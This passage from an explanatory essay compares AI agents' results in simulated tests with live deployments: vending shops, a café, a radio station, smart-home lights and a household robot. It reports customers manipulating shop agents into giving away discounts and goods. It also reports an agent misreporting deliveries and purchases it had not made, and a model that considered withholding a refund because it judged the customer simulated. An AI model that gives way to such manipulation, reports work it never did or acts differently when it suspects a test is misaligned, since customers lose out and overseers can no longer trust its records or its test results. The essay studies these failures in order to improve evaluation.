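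The simulation uses an equation to calculate what customers buy. For each product, a language model sets a normal price, a normal number of daily sales and a price elasticity, which is how much sales change when the price changes. Suppose a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2, and each 1% increase in price reduces sales by 1.5%. At $2.40, which is 20% more, the machine would sell about seven cans. The program then adjusts for the weekday, the season, the weather and the variety on offer, and adds some random variation. Each morning the agent learns what it sold, but customers never speak to it.

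Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the job. But it increased its starting $500 in only three of the five runs. In one of the other two, it treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, tried to close the business, and then tried to contact the FBI because the daily fee continued.

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic gave a newer model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the shop as a small refrigerator with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The goods, money and customers were real, but the suppliers were simulated. The agent's email tool couldn't send real emails, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler.

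The shop lost money. Customers haggled with the agent over Slack, and it handed out discount codes, lowered prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. One customer asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and the agent sold many of the cubes for less than it had paid. When someone pointed out that it was offering an employee discount although almost all its customers were Anthropic employees, the agent announced that it would end discounts, but it was offering them again within days. It also turned down an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that it could have bought for $15.

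In an interview for PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test*, Petersson said the biggest reason for the difference was that real customers could talk to the agent. The article describes the simulated customers as AI bots, which could have asked for a discount, but they were an equation that reduced drink sales when the price was too high. The agent therefore received no requests in the simulation, whether for discounts or for unusual items such as a metal cube.

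This explanation is plausible, but the two tests don't establish it. The model and its tools differed between the tests, and the real shop's customers were unusually interested in tricking an AI. The real shop also produced only one result, a bad month that could have been bad luck, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet's five simulated runs ranged from a good profit to a collapse.

Later results make bad luck a less likely explanation. By August 2025 there were seven machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, with more than 500 customers. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that none of the agents had made a meaningful profit. One agent sold $50 of store credit for $1 during a "Happy Hour", accepted an order for $50,000 of credit on those terms, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1.

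But live tests can be unrepresentative too. Customers tried to fool the agents several times a day at most locations, and Andon Labs concedes that this may have made the tests less realistic. Customers of a kitchenware shop would probably do this much less often. The real machines were therefore a good test of whether people could exploit the agents, but a poor way to predict profits in an ordinary office.

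### What the real shops changed

Andon Labs used its experience with real machines to build a second version of the simulation. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest or difficult suppliers, late and failed deliveries, and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the money in the account at the end. The original score also counted unsold stock at its purchase price, and the highest-scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet run had built up stock instead of cash.

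Meanwhile, the real shop improved. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the December report on the experiment's second phase, describes newer models, a customer database, a display of each item's cost, and a rule that the agent had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic considers the required checks one of the most effective changes, but it made many changes during the same months, and employees had begun to tire of pressing for discounts. They found other tricks instead. For example, the agent was ready to agree on January's onion price in advance, until someone mentioned that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A designer would probably not have thought to include that situation in a simulation.

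*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Petersson thought people couldn't run the vending machine much better than an AI agent. This is the operator's own judgement, but it suggests that the early failures in this simple job were mostly temporary. The article also describes a newer weakness, which appeared when about 25 journalists gave an agent dozens of requests at once to supply a conference. The agent lost track of several orders, recorded some purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything the night before. A simulation in which requests arrive one at a time would not have revealed this weakness.

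Andon Labs has since run harder businesses. Its San Francisco store opened in April 2026 with an agent that ordered too many toilet seat covers and overlooked window displays, according to the Shop! Association's *AI Store Manager Makes Some Odd Choices*. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of its café there, where the agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested using an oven in which the eggs would probably have exploded. A replica of the ordering system would have accepted the eggs, and the failure would have appeared only if the designer had also simulated the kitchen.

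Running these businesses reveals new kinds of failure but gives little evidence of how common each one is. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, calls this the "N = 1" problem. The café lost money under Gemini 3.1 Pro and seemed to do better after Andon Labs switched to GPT-5.5, but this doesn't show which model is the better manager, because Gemini managed the opening, when newspaper articles brought in unusual customers.

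Petersson's answer is to copy a real business at a chosen moment, including the agent's full history, and continue from there in a simulation. A radio station run by Gemini had played a song associated with Nazi marches after a listener asked for it. Andon Labs repeated that request 25 times for each of four models:

| Model | How often it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | More than 90% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
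| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

This method turned one real incident into a test with a measurable failure rate, much as Deployment Simulation does with old conversations. Zero failures in 25 attempts is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 11%. The method may also make the simulation harder for models to recognise. In the ordinary vending simulation, Claude Fable 5 considered withholding a refund because the customer wasn't real. Petersson reports that models seem much less aware of a simulation when it starts from a real history, especially in the first few turns. The method is therefore better suited to testing a single decision than to simulating another year of business.

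### Lights that were slow to turn off

Tests with physical devices can compare the same action in live and simulated settings more closely than tests with two shops can. In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) sent commands to lights in a real home and ran the same commands in a smart-home simulator. For example, a program turned off a light and checked a tenth of a second later whether the command had worked. The researchers filmed the real light with a camera, having first confirmed that the camera could reliably distinguish on from off.

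The simulator passed all 240 trials on every check. The results in the home depended on what the researchers checked:

| Check | Simulated passes that failed in the home |
|---|---|
| Software reported the command complete at the first reading | 240 of 240 |
| Software reported the right state after the chosen delay | 20 of 240 |
| Camera saw the right state after the chosen delay | 42 of 240 |
| Light was in the right state once it had settled | 0 of 240 |

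The simulator was right every time about whether the light ended up off, but wrong in 17.5% of trials about whether it was off when the program checked. The failures that the camera caught lasted less than a second, which doesn't matter for a lamp. But a similar delay could cause trouble in the kitchenware shop. If the payment company lists a refund as pending for a minute, an agent that checks immediately may conclude that the refund failed and send the money again. The same agent would pass on a replica that updates instantly.

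These 240 trials used fixed commands. In another 32 trials, an AI agent planned and carried out the actions, and the results followed the same pattern. The camera recorded 12 brief failures, but the light always ended up in the right state.

Zhan and colleagues used a second simulator to try to catch the first one's mistakes, but the two never disagreed on a trial that both could judge. On the camera check, the second simulator passed all 120 trials it could judge, although 21 of them had failed in the home. The simulators had the same blind spot, so their agreement provided no extra evidence.

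A few real measurements were more useful. The researchers used some trials to estimate when a test that passed in simulation would fail on real devices, then predicted the results for a different setup, in which opening a door turned on a lamp. In all eleven sessions, these predictions beat a simple baseline that ignored which property was being checked, but in seven of the last eight, a table of each device's past delays did even better.

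Most of this evidence comes from one home. In an office and a second home with other equipment, the software's reports and the final states always matched the simulator's. The researchers attribute this to switches that report a change only after the device confirms it. The cameras there couldn't time events shorter than a second, so we don't know whether those lights were also slow.

### A robot in a home and in its copy

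In *RobotAgentBench* (October 2026), Mao, Cao and colleagues made a much more elaborate comparison. They measured and photographed a real home, rebuilt it in a simulator, and adjusted the objects and physics until movements recorded in the home had the same results in the simulator. Then they ran matched household tasks in both, with 30 attempts per task in each.

The study compared three ways of controlling the robot. Codex, a coding agent based on GPT-6 Astra, wrote programs to move it. The other two, InternVLA-A1.5 and OpenWAM-Alpha, are models trained on demonstrations of the tasks. The table shows average scores out of 100, with the simulated score first.

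| System | Average of five abilities | Handling objects | Open-ended household jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 34.2 / 31.9 | 35.8 / 33.0 | 8.7 / 6.0 |
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 / 13.5 | 11.8 / 10.7 | 1.4 / 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 / 8.2 | 14.5 / 10.0 | 2.4 / 0.0 |

All three systems had a slightly worse overall average in the real home than in the simulated one, and their ranking stayed the same. The live and simulated results agreed much more closely here than they did for the websites, probably because the tasks matched and the simulated home was such a careful copy.

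The simulated ranking is less reliable for the separate abilities. OpenWAM-Alpha handled objects better than InternVLA-A1.5 in the simulation and slightly worse in the home. Their order also reversed on open-ended jobs, such as preparing dinner. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them, but someone choosing between the two models for either purpose shouldn't rely on the simulated ranking. Codex's lead in both columns was large enough that it ranked first in both the simulation and the home.

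OpenWAM-Alpha also shows that a simulation can closely match a model's average score without reproducing its weaknesses. The model's average fell by only 0.3 points, but its score for handling objects fell by 4.5, while its scores for choosing the right object and coping with disturbances rose by 2.5 and 1.3.

Mao and colleagues attribute the lower real-world scores to more complicated physical contact and more visual clutter. They tested in the same home they copied for the simulation, so the results don't show how well the simulation would predict a robot's performance in someone else's kitchen.

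### Where the differences come from

Liu and colleagues sort the possible causes into four groups: what the agent sees, what it can do, how the world responds, and what the test rewards. These are the parts of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that acts step by step. The table applies the four groups to the cases above and to the kitchenware shop.

| Cause | Case from these tests | Possible case in the shop |
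|---|---|---|
| What the agent sees | Only real vending customers sent messages | A customer writes in another language |
| What it can do | Only the real shopkeeper could offer a customer a personal discount | The live system has two refund tools with similar names |
| How the world responds | A real light takes a moment to turn off | A refund stays pending |
| What the test rewards | The first vending simulation counted unsold stock at full cost | The test ignores a fee for each refund |

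The first cause can affect a test even if every tool is a perfect copy. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which models received requests in several languages but had to call tools that accepted only English values. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but then filled in a value in the customer's language. GPT-5's error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese, and Qwen3-Next-80B's rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. Because Qwen made fewer errors than GPT-5 in English but more in Chinese, a shop with customers in both languages could choose the wrong agent by testing only in English.

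The groups are a useful checklist, but a single failure can belong to several. The vending agent gave too many discounts because customers asked for them, it was able to grant them, and perhaps customers who got one came back for more. Anthropic also suspects that the model's training to be helpful made it give in too easily. That tendency is a property of the agent, but the simulation didn't reveal it because nobody there asked for anything.

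To find out how much each cause contributes, a designer can add the differences to the simulation one at a time. Liu and colleagues suggest adding typing errors, tools with confusingly similar names, temporary failures or hidden fees while keeping the task the same. The shop's designer could make refunds on the replica stay pending for a minute in one test, and let the simulated customers haggle in another. If the agent's score falls to its live level with the delay but hardly changes with the haggling, the delay is the likelier cause. The designer should still check that the agent fails the same requests in the delayed simulation as it does live, because the two scores could match by coincidence.
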